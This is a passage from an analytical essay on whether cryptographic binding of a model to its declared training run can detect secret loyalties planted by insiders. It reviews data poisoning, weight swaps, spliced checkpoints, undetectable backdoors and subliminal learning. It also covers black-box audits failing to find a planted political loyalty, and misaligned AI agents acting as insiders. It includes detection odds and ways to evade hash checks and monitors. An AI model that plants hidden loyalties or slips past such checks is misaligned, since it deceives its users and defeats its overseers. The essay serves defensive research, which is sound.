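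A model that writes training data for its successor is a closer counterpart to Thompson's compiler. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on a loyalty in this way. They cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's writing on unrelated subjects if both models derive from the same base model. If a loyalty were passed on like this, even a careful reader of the declared data might find nothing wrong with it.

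A more recent case involves Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. According to Krebs on Security (2021), intruders had inserted a backdoor called Sunburst into Orion by February 2020, and SolarWinds then signed the software and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. An analysis published by Google Cloud found several files containing the backdoor on SolarWinds' update site, with signatures dating from March to May 2020. A customer who checked the signature on one of these files would have found it valid, because the file had come from SolarWinds.

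SolarWinds is a good example of a valid signature on a malicious file, but it isn't an in-run attack. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the intruders' malware waited on a build server until SolarWinds began compiling Orion, then replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the malware put the original file back when the build finished. The finished product didn't match the official source code, so a verifier who rebuilt Orion from that source on a clean machine and compared the result with the update would have had a good chance of noticing. The case supports binding because it shows why a signature on the finished file isn't enough. It would have resembled the ministry's case only if a SolarWinds programmer had written the backdoor into the official source.

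Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a software industry framework for threats like these. It sets requirements for recording where software came from and how its producer built it. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* says of a producer who deliberately ships harmful code: "This kind of attack cannot be directly mitigated through SLSA controls." It advises customers to find another basis for trust, such as a large community of people reading open-source code, or a company with strong legal and reputational reasons not to ship harmful code. It calls the decision "a judgement call with no straightforward answer". SLSA's *Supply chain threats* gives SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious, as an example of this kind of attack.

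The framework leaves this threat out because it measures integrity against the producer's intentions. One of SLSA's stated benefits is that software reaches consumers as its producer intended. If a chief executive orders a secret loyalty, the loyal model is what the producer intended, and the chain of records serves its purpose by showing that the model arrived unaltered.

The engineer in the ministry's case, by contrast, acted against the employer's wishes. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* treats an authorised developer who makes an unauthorised change as an insider threat, and the usual remedy is to have a second person approve every change. The engineer's examples could still have passed if they were disguised to look harmless or if the reviewer approved them without looking. SLSA lists both among the threats it doesn't yet address.

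Reviewing training data is also harder than reviewing code. SLSA gives the example of a malicious message inside an image file, which a reviewer can't understand from the file's raw contents. It suggests that the review system display the image. But a reviewer who looks at every example in a training set still can't be sure what a model will learn from all of them together without training it. The advice about open-source communities is not much help either, because most of the data for the later stages of training is private.

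### Does anyone confuse the two claims?

The specialists who design proofs of a model's training history mostly do not mistake them for proof of its loyalty. Choi and colleagues present verified training data as an aid to auditing, since an auditor who knows what a model learned from can choose better tests. Mithril Security also distinguishes the two claims in its technical documentation for AICert. Banerjee and Aarne treat swapped weights and poisoning as separate problems, using signatures and checksums against the first and data auditing against the second.

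The clearest exception is Aguirre and Millet's claim that a verifier using AICert can attest that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". They may have meant that the verifier would also inspect the data for backdoors after confirming it, but in the passage they mention only comparing the data with its hash.

The word "integrity" can cause a milder confusion. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* uses a similar definition that covers the training data as well as the weights. A model with integrity by these definitions would have no planted loyalty of either kind. In cryptography, an integrity check shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody hashed it. A certificate headed "integrity verified" could therefore be accurate in the cryptographic sense, but a buyer might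 take it to mean that the model has no planted loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne come close to this in a footnote, where they write that auditors who can't reproduce a training run "may struggle to rule out foul play". That is true, but auditors who do reproduce the run rule out only foul play that took place outside the declared run, and a reader could easily conclude that they have ruled out all of it.

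Outright confusion is rare in these texts, but specialists wrote them, largely for other specialists. None of them records how a procurement officer or a minister interprets a certificate, so the objection may hold for the people who build these systems but not for their customers.

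## Insider attacks that binding closes, and on what conditions

A ministry that understands the limits of its certificate still has good reason to ask for one. Without binding, a single employee with access to the right server could replace the model overnight, and reading the training data would not reveal the swap. Binding makes this kind of attack much harder, though how much harder depends on the size of the change and on who wrote the record that the verifier checks the model against.

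### Changes to the finished weights

Even if the engineer in the ministry case had left the training data alone, a colleague who loads models onto the servers could have trained a separate copy of the model to favour the deputy minister and served that copy instead. Banerjee points out in an essay of his own that such a swap bypasses every defence that works on the data.

The remedy is to compare the hash of the weights on the server with the signed hash at the end of the training record. The comparison works equally well against subtle and crude loyalties, and the verifier doesn't need to know what the altered weights do. But the verifier must hash the file that the server is actually using. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. An ordinary monitoring program would run on machines that the deployment engineer administers, and the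 engineer could make it report any hash. An attacker could also evade periodic checks by restoring the original file before the next one, as the SolarWinds intruders did with the source file they had altered.

Banerjee and Aarne would also require several people to authorise each deployment, with an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint and a log of who approved it. A deployment engineer with access would then also need an accomplice.

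Somebody on the post-training team could instead fine-tune the finished weights further. The new weights would not match the final hash in the record, so the same comparison would catch the change. This assumes that the record has a definite end. Developers often update a model after release to fix faults or add skills, and every legitimate update also changes the hash, so somebody has to extend the declared run to cover it and sign a new reference hash. If that approval is a formality, a poisoned update can be included in the declared run, and the poisoned weights will then pass the hash comparison.

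Anyone who can write to the storage system could also edit the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider this fairly easy to detect, because weights set to zero are conspicuous and random noise makes the model's predictions abruptly worse than at the last logged checkpoint. Banerjee adds that developers in a hurry may not look at their logs. Both signs come from crude edits, though, and an attacker who wants a loyal model would try to avoid damaging it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) cites an attack that changes only the final layer of a trained face-recognition network to affect one selected person.

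If someone makes such an edit after training ends, the hash changes no matter how subtle the edit is. Edits during training are harder to catch because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, the weights change so often that there is no stable hash to compare them with. Developers could in principle store the weights, the data batch and the random seeds at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to create serious storage bottlenecks.

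### Changes during the run

An attack during training would likely come from an engineer who operates the run and helps prepare its record. The verifier then has to judge from the reported data and checkpoints whether the run happened as described. Choi and colleagues simulated several such attacks in 2023 on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so each segment between checkpoints covered about 490 million tokens.

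An engineer can falsify the record by training one model on the declared data and another on undeclared data, then submitting the early checkpoints of one with the later checkpoints of the other. Choi and colleagues made such a record by switching runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights appeared to change much more at the join than between other checkpoints, so the verifier could tell which segment to re-run. The memorisation test, which checks for signs that a model has recently trained on particular examples, also detected the join. A checkpoint normally keeps some trace of several earlier segments, but here the traces of everything before the join disappeared at once. Artificial checkpoints added to smooth out the jump failed the same test, even when it used only 1% of the data, because no training had produced them.

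Data subtraction means reporting examples that the model never trained on. A developer might do this to claim credit for safety training it skipped, or an insider might do it to make room for undeclared examples without changing the total. Choi and colleagues left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment. Again using 1% of the examples, they estimated an upper limit on how much was missing. This limit consistently separated honest segments from tampered ones, even when little was missing. A high limit doesn't prove that anything is missing, but it gives the verifier a reason to re-run the segment.

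Training on extra, unreported data is the most direct way to plant a loyalty during the run, and it is harder to detect. The memorisation test doesn't help because the verifier can't look for traces of examples it has never seen. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text of the same kind or 5% more text of a different kind, code from GitHub, to one segment of training. The memorisation test did not detect even the 50% addition. But in both cases the weights moved suspiciously far during the segment, and re-running it produced different weights from those reported. To use the first sign, the verifier needs to know roughly how far the weights should have moved, which may mean re-running a few other segments for comparison.

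The additions that Choi and colleagues tested were large compared with what a backdoor needs. The smallest was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. An earlier experiment planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which Banerjee and Aarne estimate at about 287,000 tokens, or 0.06% of a segment. That is about 85 times smaller, though the comparison is rough because the backdoor experiment used larger models. A loyalty probably needs more examples than a backdoor, which should make it easier to catch. But 10,000 undeclared examples of 1,000 tokens each would total 10 million tokens, about 40% of the smallest addition tested.

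Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted this way. It also can't detect attacks that change the weights only slightly, which may be enough for a backdoor. They leave open whether false settings could disguise larger changes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the weakness against small harmful additions as one reason verifying training data remains an open problem.

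### Checking one step at a time

Later work has narrowed this gap, at least for small models. In *PoTS*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) describe a check for single training steps, in which a model learns from one batch of examples. They have insiders in mind, and suggest that the auditor could be the training team's supervisor. After each step, the engineer reports the batch and the new weights. The auditor repeats the step from the same old weights, using the reported batch, and compares the results. If the engineer used a different batch, the two sets of weights will differ by more than rounding can explain.

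To save computing, the auditor updates only the model's last layer or last few layers. The calculation that adjusts the weights starts from the last layer, and Seddik and colleagues found this layer especially sensitive to poisoned examples. In some of their tests, the check took a third as long as the training step.

The experiments covered four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In three of them, checking only the last layer revealed an undeclared batch once about 10% of its examples were poisoned. In the fourth, a version of Meta's Llama, the same check revealed the batch only when 50% were poisoned. The Llama model was also the easiest of the four to backdoor at low poisoning rates. With 10% of a batch poisoned, it refused legitimate requests 56% of the time when the trigger was present, though the results varied widely between runs. Checking a few more layers improved detection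 for this model. The method also detected when an engineer secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps between reports, which produced a clearer signal than a single poisoned batch.

This improves on the 2023 results, but Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, not pre-training or reinforcement learning, and the auditor needs the same hardware as the engineer. Detection also got worse when the auditor checked several steps together, because errors from the frozen layers accumulated. The lowest poisoning rate the researchers tested was 10%, which is fairly high. One undeclared document of average length would make up only about 0.2% of a batch the size of those in the GPT-2 experiments.

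If a developer made its training fully deterministic, an honest re-run would match the record exactly, so even a small discrepancy would count as evidence. Banerjee and Aarne call deterministic, replicable training a promising direction for research.

Re-running a step also requires access to the data, which the developer may refuse. Chang and colleagues propose a check for disputes over model ownership that doesn't require access to the full training data. The verifier generates synthetic data that would move the weights along the reported path, then checks whether it resembles a small sample of the kind of data the developer claims to have used. Chang and colleagues argue that realistic data is hard to find for a forged record. The check helps against invented training histories, but a few poisoned examples in an otherwise genuine run would probably make little difference to its result.

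### When the verifier checks only some steps

Even if each check takes a third as long as a training step, checking every step of a large run would be expensive, so a verifier will usually check a random sample. The odds follow from the same calculation as in the zero-knowledge design. If d of a run's N steps deviate from the record and the verifier checks k steps, the chance that it checks at least one deviant step is approximately

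1 − (1 − d/N)ᵏ.

For an invented run of 1,000,000 steps, of which the verifier checks 1,000, this gives:

| Deviant steps | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 250 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.996% |

The verifier would have to check 990,000 of the million steps to have a 99% chance of catching a single deviant one. If somebody slipped 250 undeclared documents into the run, one per step (the row for 250 steps), the verifier would check none of the affected steps nearly four times out of five.

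These figures also assume that re-running a deviant step always exposes it. If it does so only one time in ten, the chance of catching at least one of 10,000 deviant steps falls from 99.996% to 63%, the same as it was for 1,000 steps before. Deterministic training would fix this problem, but the verifier would still learn nothing about the steps it doesn't check.

A modest chance of detection may deter some people. Choi and colleagues assume an attacker who will lie about the data only if the lie is very likely to succeed. An engineer who faces prison might not accept a 22% chance of getting caught, but someone working for a foreign government, with a way out of the country, might. These odds do not apply to the finished weights, because one hash covers the whole file and the verifier does not need to sample.

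### Random numbers that the trainer can choose

Pre-training starts from random weights, and in some kinds of model a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers alone. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is as accurate as promised when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has kept a secret key, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

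One of their constructions uses an algorithm called Random Fourier Features, which gives the model a random first layer and never trains it. For an input x, such as a loan application written as a list of numbers, the classifier computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, and each bᵢ is a random offset. ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and the input x. Training sets only the wᵢ. A positive total might mean "approve" and a negative one "reject".

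The dishonest trainer follows this algorithm on the bank's own data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern tied to the key. Adding the key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, so every term in the sum changes sign and the decision reverses. This works whatever values training gives the wᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody can efficiently tell these numbers from numbers drawn from the correct distribution, even with all the weights and training data, unless they can also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are very hard.

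The trainer could therefore produce the backdoored classifier and still prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data. Whether the attack counts as out-of-run depends on how the declaration specifies the random numbers. If the declaration only lists them, the tampered run matches it. But if it states that they came from a particular public procedure, a verifier can repeat the procedure and see that the numbers are different.

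Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the trainer from choosing the random numbers. The verifier can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. In a simple version of the joint method, each server picks a number and publishes a hash of it, then all of them reveal their numbers and use the sum. As long as one server is honest, the others can't steer the result, because they had to commit before seeing its number.

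Choi and colleagues' seed rule, which derives the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, has a similar effect without a second party. The trainer may add only a 32-bit number, so it can choose from about 4.3 billion seeds for any one dataset. But it can only search them by trial and error, and the chance that one of them produces the hidden pattern is negligible.

Bogdanov and colleagues also help explain why this works. They study deeper networks with a random, untrained first layer, in which some pairs of very different inputs give almost the same output. Such pairs exist even when the network is trained honestly, but finding one would take far too much computing. A dishonest trainer can produce them because it built the first layer around a secret key. If the seed determines the first layer instead, the trainer can't find these pairs any more easily than anyone else can.

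The seed rule has to cover how the run drew its starting weights. A commitment to those weights, like the one in the zero-knowledge design for frontier training runs, fixes them but does not by itself show that they were random. If a run starts from an existing model, the verifier also needs a proof for the earlier run, since the weights could already contain a hidden loyalty.

Tampered randomness is probably not much of a threat to large language models, which normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors of this kind could survive such training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since put their construction into practice, but Bogdanov and colleagues report that it gives the holder of the key less power than an outsider can get without the key. Their own, much stronger backdoor still needs an untrained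 first layer. They also mention a construction that covers some language models, but it relies on a form of code-scrambling too slow for practical use. All of these attacks let someone with a key manipulate particular outputs, which is much less than making a model serve a politician's interests. Still, hashing a dataset takes very little computation, so there is not much reason to leave such attacks possible.

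### Who writes the declaration

None of these checks help if the attacker controls the verifier or the signing keys. They also all compare the model with a declaration that somebody at the developer writes.

Goldwasser and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Their remedies suit a customer who decides how to train the model and hires a company only for its computers. They call the case where the company also supplies the expertise "considerably harder to handle" and leave it for future work. The ministry is in this harder position. It could not have specified how to train a language model, so when it checks that the developer followed the recipe, it is checking against a recipe the developer wrote.

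How far binding constrains an insider therefore depends largely on how much of the declaration they control. The deployment engineer controls none of it. Any change they make to the weights is out-of-run, and a hash comparison will reveal it as long as they can't interfere with the comparison. They can still change things the hash doesn't cover, such as the system prompt.

A data curator, who selects and cleans training examples, writes part of the declaration. Binding stops the curator from changing the files after the developer publishes the dataset's hash, but not before. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for every change to a dataset, and a log of each change from the moment the data arrives. These measures make it harder for a curator to act alone or deny responsibility later, though reviewers can still miss a disguised example.

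An insider can also be an AI agent. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned agents among their possible attackers because AI companies already use models to write code and want them to automate AI research. How much binding constrains an agent depends on its permissions, much as it does for a person. An agent that can only copy files to servers is in the same position as the deployment engineer, and one that generates or filters training data is in the same position as the curator.

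The head of post-training decides which datasets, reward definitions and additional training stages go into the run. If a junior engineer secretly fine-tunes the finished model on briefings that favour the deputy minister, the hash changes and the verifier rejects the model. If the head of post-training schedules the same fine-tuning as a final stage, with the stated purpose of improving the model's briefings, it becomes part of the declared run and the verifier accepts the result. The resulting loyalty could be identical in both cases. The head of post-training also oversees reinforcement learning, which the method of Choi and colleagues doesn't cover because the model generates much of its own training data during the run, so nobody can hash that data in advance.

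A chief executive can tell others what to put in the declaration and then approve it, even if they never touch a file. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders may also influence the company's internal reviews. With an outside verifier, the executive could no longer quietly have the weights swapped, but could still order a change through the proper channels. Binding would not detect that change, because it would be declared and authorised.

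The law may have a similar difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne expect that American prosecutors would charge most insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, unless a foreign government was involved, in which case the Economic Espionage Act would clearly apply. As far as they know, no court has tested whether the computer fraud law covers employees who use their authorized access to subvert a model.

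Binding still makes things harder for a disloyal executive, who could otherwise get one cooperative engineer to replace a file. The change now has to go through the recorded run, where curators, reviewers and engineers may see it and ask what it is for. The protection this gives depends on how many of them can see enough to understand the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing data filtering among separate teams so that no ordinary insider knows the whole pipeline, but they acknowledge that this concentrates power among the few people who do.

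## Loyalties planted through the declared training data

The engineer in the ministry case only had to get the slanted briefings into the training files before the developer hashed them. The developer then trained the model on the briefings and included them in the proof as part of its normal procedures. The engineer never touched the finished weights or falsified a record.

### How a planted example passes every check

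Suppose the engineer saves the briefings in a folder of writing samples that the developer has set aside for fine-tuning. The developer's commitment then covers them along with everything else in the folder.

A verifier who re-runs a segment of the training will also train on the briefings and get the reported weights. The memorisation test will correctly find traces of the briefings, because the model did learn from them. The hash of the final weights will also match the record.

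The commitment does preserve evidence. Without it, the engineer could delete the briefings as soon as the clerk complained, and investigators would find no trace of them. The commitment lets investigators insist on seeing exactly the files that the model trained on, and a log of changes may show who added each one. Banerjee and Aarne also want better methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to specific training examples, so that investigators would not have to read everything.

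All of this helps only once somebody is suspicious. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, treats a tamper-proof record of the training data as one of three basic protections, alongside preventing swaps of deployed models and auditing the finished model. The record stops an attacker from inserting untracked data. The developer still has to filter out poisoned examples in the record or use the saved data to guide its audits.

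### Public text and private examples

An outsider has already poisoned a model's pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could use the planted text to get past the model's safety restrictions. If DeepSeek had offered a proof that R1's weights came from a declared training run, the proof would have been valid, because the repositories were part of the training data.

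Somebody can plant a loyalty through the declared training data even if everyone at the developer is honest. The developer downloads a page, hashes it, trains on it and publishes an accurate record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the record include the web address and date of each page, so that an investigator can trace a bad page to its source. But the investigator can't tell from the address why somebody wrote the page, and the developer has far too many pages to read.

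Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, so an attacker could poison this private data by getting a job with a contractor instead of the developer. Banerjee and Aarne advise treating bought data with extra suspicion. They also think developers probably vet fine-tuning data less carefully than web text, because developers expect attacks from the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. An insider may also know how the data filters work.

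Pre-training data is largely public, but there is far too much of it for people to read. There is much less fine-tuning data, so a team of verifiers could read a good part of it, but only if the developer lets them.

### The experiment with 250 documents

In the backdoor experiment with 250 documents, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This did not plant a loyalty, because gibberish advances nobody's interests, except perhaps those of someone who wants the model to fail. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pre-training, without first turning each model into an assistant.

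Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier work usually described poisoning as a percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to affect a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the model's training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may make up for the extra clean text.

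They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the engineer did. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a large, varied dataset to cancel the effect of a few bad files.

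Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that normally follow pre-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more examples. Lamerton and Roger's comparison of their narrow loyalty with a fixed-trigger backdoor suggests that it does, so 250 is a poor guide to how many examples a loyalty needs.

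### How good would a filter have to be?

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250 documents to estimate how much poisoned text an attacker would have to produce to get past a good filter. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. They take the average poisoned document to be 1,150 tokens long, so 250 documents contain 287,500 tokens. For that much to get through, the attacker must insert

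287,500 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 287,500,000 tokens,

or about 0.00029% of the training data. The same calculation for other filters gives:

| Share of poisoned text the filter removes | Tokens the attacker must insert | Documents | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 287,500 | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 28.75 million | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287.5 million | 250,000 | 0.00029% |
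| 99.99% | 2.875 billion | 2.5 million | 0.0029% |

These numbers depend on 250 documents being enough to poison a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues poisoned, which may not be true. The documents in their experiment were also longer than those assumed here, averaging 1,680 tokens. At that length, the attacker must insert 420 million tokens to get past the 99.9% filter, which doesn't change the result much.

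The assumption that the filter catches each document independently is more doubtful. One attacker's documents will probably resemble one another, so a real filter might catch nearly all of them or hardly any. The estimate also assumes that the filter never removes clean text, which Banerjee and Aarne point out is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly removed 1% of the clean text would discard a trillion tokens. Finally, the estimate is for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, and a hidden loyalty could require much more poisoned data.

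The attack is harder than the percentages suggest, because somebody would have to write 250,000 documents and get them onto pages that the developer collects. A well-resourced attacker might manage it. Souly and colleagues cite an argument that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pre-training dataset. That is about 900 times the share in Banerjee and Aarne's estimate. Their calculation is best taken as an illustration of why rare poison is hard to filter out, and the actual amounts are quite uncertain.

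An insider could replace the filter with a weaker one, and a binding proof that starts from the filtered dataset would not reveal this. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a filter, and regularly feeding it known malicious samples to check that it still catches them. They would also keep its workings secret so that attackers can't practise evading it. Secrecy makes it harder for an outside verifier to judge how well the filter works, though the developer could publish the filter's hash and later prove that it ran that filter.

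### An experiment that did plant a loyalty

Lamerton and Roger planted their narrow loyalty through fine-tuning data, as the engineer did. They used Qwen-2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user held extreme views that favoured the chosen politician, the trained models encouraged the user to act on them.

In 200 test conversations that met the activation condition, the three models displayed the loyalty 70%, 69.5% and 70% of the time. They displayed it in at most 2.5% of conversations when the condition was absent, and in at most 1% when the user supported a different politician. Another AI model scored the conversations. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 45. The other five were false positives, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

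They then audited the models with five fixed black-box techniques, such as asking a model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its reply and letting it continue. An auditor who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty never detected it, and neither did one who also knew the activation condition. Once the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, the detection rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the technique and the model.

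Each of these zeros comes from 30 replies to only ten prompts. A technique that worked 10% of the time would still fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, and more often if replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. So a single zero doesn't rule out a modest detection rate. But every technique scored zero on every model until the auditor knew who the politician was, which makes it unlikely that any technique works well without that knowledge.

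Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent plays the user and adapts its questions during the conversation. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level of auditor knowledge. Its scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from the original ones unless the auditor knew both the politician and the activation condition. With that knowledge, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of the audits, well below the 70% in the earlier tests. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar answers in 70% of its audits, apparently because a weak model will sometimes help an extremist without being loyal to anyone.

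Lamerton and Roger regard the weaker activation under Petri as a limitation of their models. The loyalty was so narrow that it often failed to appear in conversations unlike those used in training. This also made the loyalty harder for an auditor to find. They expect a well-resourced attacker could make it activate more reliably.

In January 2026, four months before these results, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. This now looks too optimistic for a narrow loyalty, at least when the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect. It may still hold for a general loyalty, which an auditor would have many more chances to notice. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and think examining a model's internals may work better.

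### Looking for the poisoned examples

Lamerton and Roger had much more success when they examined the training data. They trained three more models on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned, keeping the amount of poisoned material roughly the same and changing only the number of ordinary conversations. The loyalty still took hold, with activation rates between 55.5% and 64.5%. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that clean data offers little protection.

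Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Poisoned conversations to expect among 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
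| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Even in the most diluted mixture, a person who read the three top-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one. Lamerton and Roger argue that one such conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is surely right in this case, since a fine-tuning dataset should not contain an assistant that encourages political violence.

These are very small numbers, and the monitor apparently missed more than half of the poisoned conversations. It also gave the top rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample. These false positives hardly matter when one conversation in 30 is poisoned, but they would matter a great deal if poisoned conversations were rarer.

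A developer might run the same monitor over a million conversations, 100 of them poisoned. If the monitor gave its top rating to 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the others, roughly as it did here, it would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 20,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer would have to read about 500 flagged conversations to find each poisoned one. This estimate of false alarms may be too high, because the ordinary conversations used here came from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between real people and chatbots, and a developer's own hand-picked examples would probably cause fewer.

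The engineer's briefings would also be much harder to recognise than an incitement to violence. Government briefings often take one department's side in a dispute over money, sometimes for good reasons. The engineer's briefings are suspicious because they always favour the same deputy minister. A monitor that checks one file at a time can't detect that pattern, and neither can a human reviewer who is given a few files from the folder.

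### Data that looks clean

Training text can pass on a trait without ever mentioning it, so sometimes a reader may find nothing to notice. Researchers first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

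The original experiments also used computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images as well as text.

Nobody has settled how this works. According to one proposal, a model's word probabilities are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely. Those tokens then turn up slightly more often in the teacher's lists, and a student trained to produce them becomes more likely to produce "owl" as well. This would help explain why the effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model, since they would have the same entanglements. A shared base model may not be necessary, though, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

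Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on. It also tended to disappear when the system prompt differed between training and testing. They concluded that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Feng and colleagues later updated all the weights and got strong transfer once they had enough data. They argue that the earlier failures came from particular training choices.

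Both groups found that the same data can be harmless or harmful depending on how the developer trains on it, which makes their disagreement useful to a verifier. In one comparison by Feng and colleagues, two students learned from the same lists by different but standard methods. One named the cat, the teacher's favourite, 3% of the time and the other 87%. An auditor who only read the lists could not have predicted the difference. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of machine-written data take the training method into account. Binding ties the model to a particular method as well as a particular dataset, so the auditor can test that combination.

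A secret loyalty is much more complex than a fondness for cats. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the original technique failed to transfer a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans. Even simple preferences transferred to a meaningful degree in only one of four models, though the same paper also develops a stronger version of the technique. Feng and colleagues cite another recent paper on transferring learned skills and backdoors this way, but they consider it an open question which complex behaviours can transfer.

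Researchers described inductive backdoors in December 2025. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, the model acquires both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, and neither has to appear in the training data. Each example is harmless when read alone, so someone who checks the examples one at a time would not find the backdoor, which the model learns from them in combination.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did something similar for a benign purpose, to let a dataset's owner tell whether someone had trained a model on it. They altered less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and small models (135 million to 1.4 billion parameters) learned a secret response that appeared nowhere in the data. The response was a random string of tokens, so it too was far simpler than a loyalty.

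Phantom Transfer, a method from February 2026, produced poisoned fine-tuning data that an AI judge failed to filter out even when told what to look for. But Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges have since often found traces of the planted preference by reading the data.

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors or subliminal learning in a dataset. Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods could defeat the kind of monitoring that worked on their own data. But experiments with innocent-looking data have mostly planted simple preferences, triggers or secret strings, while the experiment that planted a loyalty used data that looked alarming. Forethought asks, as a question for research, whether innocent-looking data could instil a secret loyalty capable of sophisticated harm.

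### Inherited weights and machine-written data

A developer could vet every example in its own dataset and still produce a model with a hidden loyalty, because many training runs start from weights that somebody else trained. Suppose the ministry's supplier downloads a model and fine-tunes it on 10,000 harmless briefings. The supplier can prove that the final weights came from that model and those briefings. But if the downloaded model already favoured the deputy minister, the fine-tuned model may too.

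In the notation used earlier, with the starting weights written separately from the rest of the procedure, the supplier's run is

W₂ = T(D₂, M₂, s₂; W₁),

and the run that produced the starting model is

W₁ = T(D₁, M₁, s₁; W₀).

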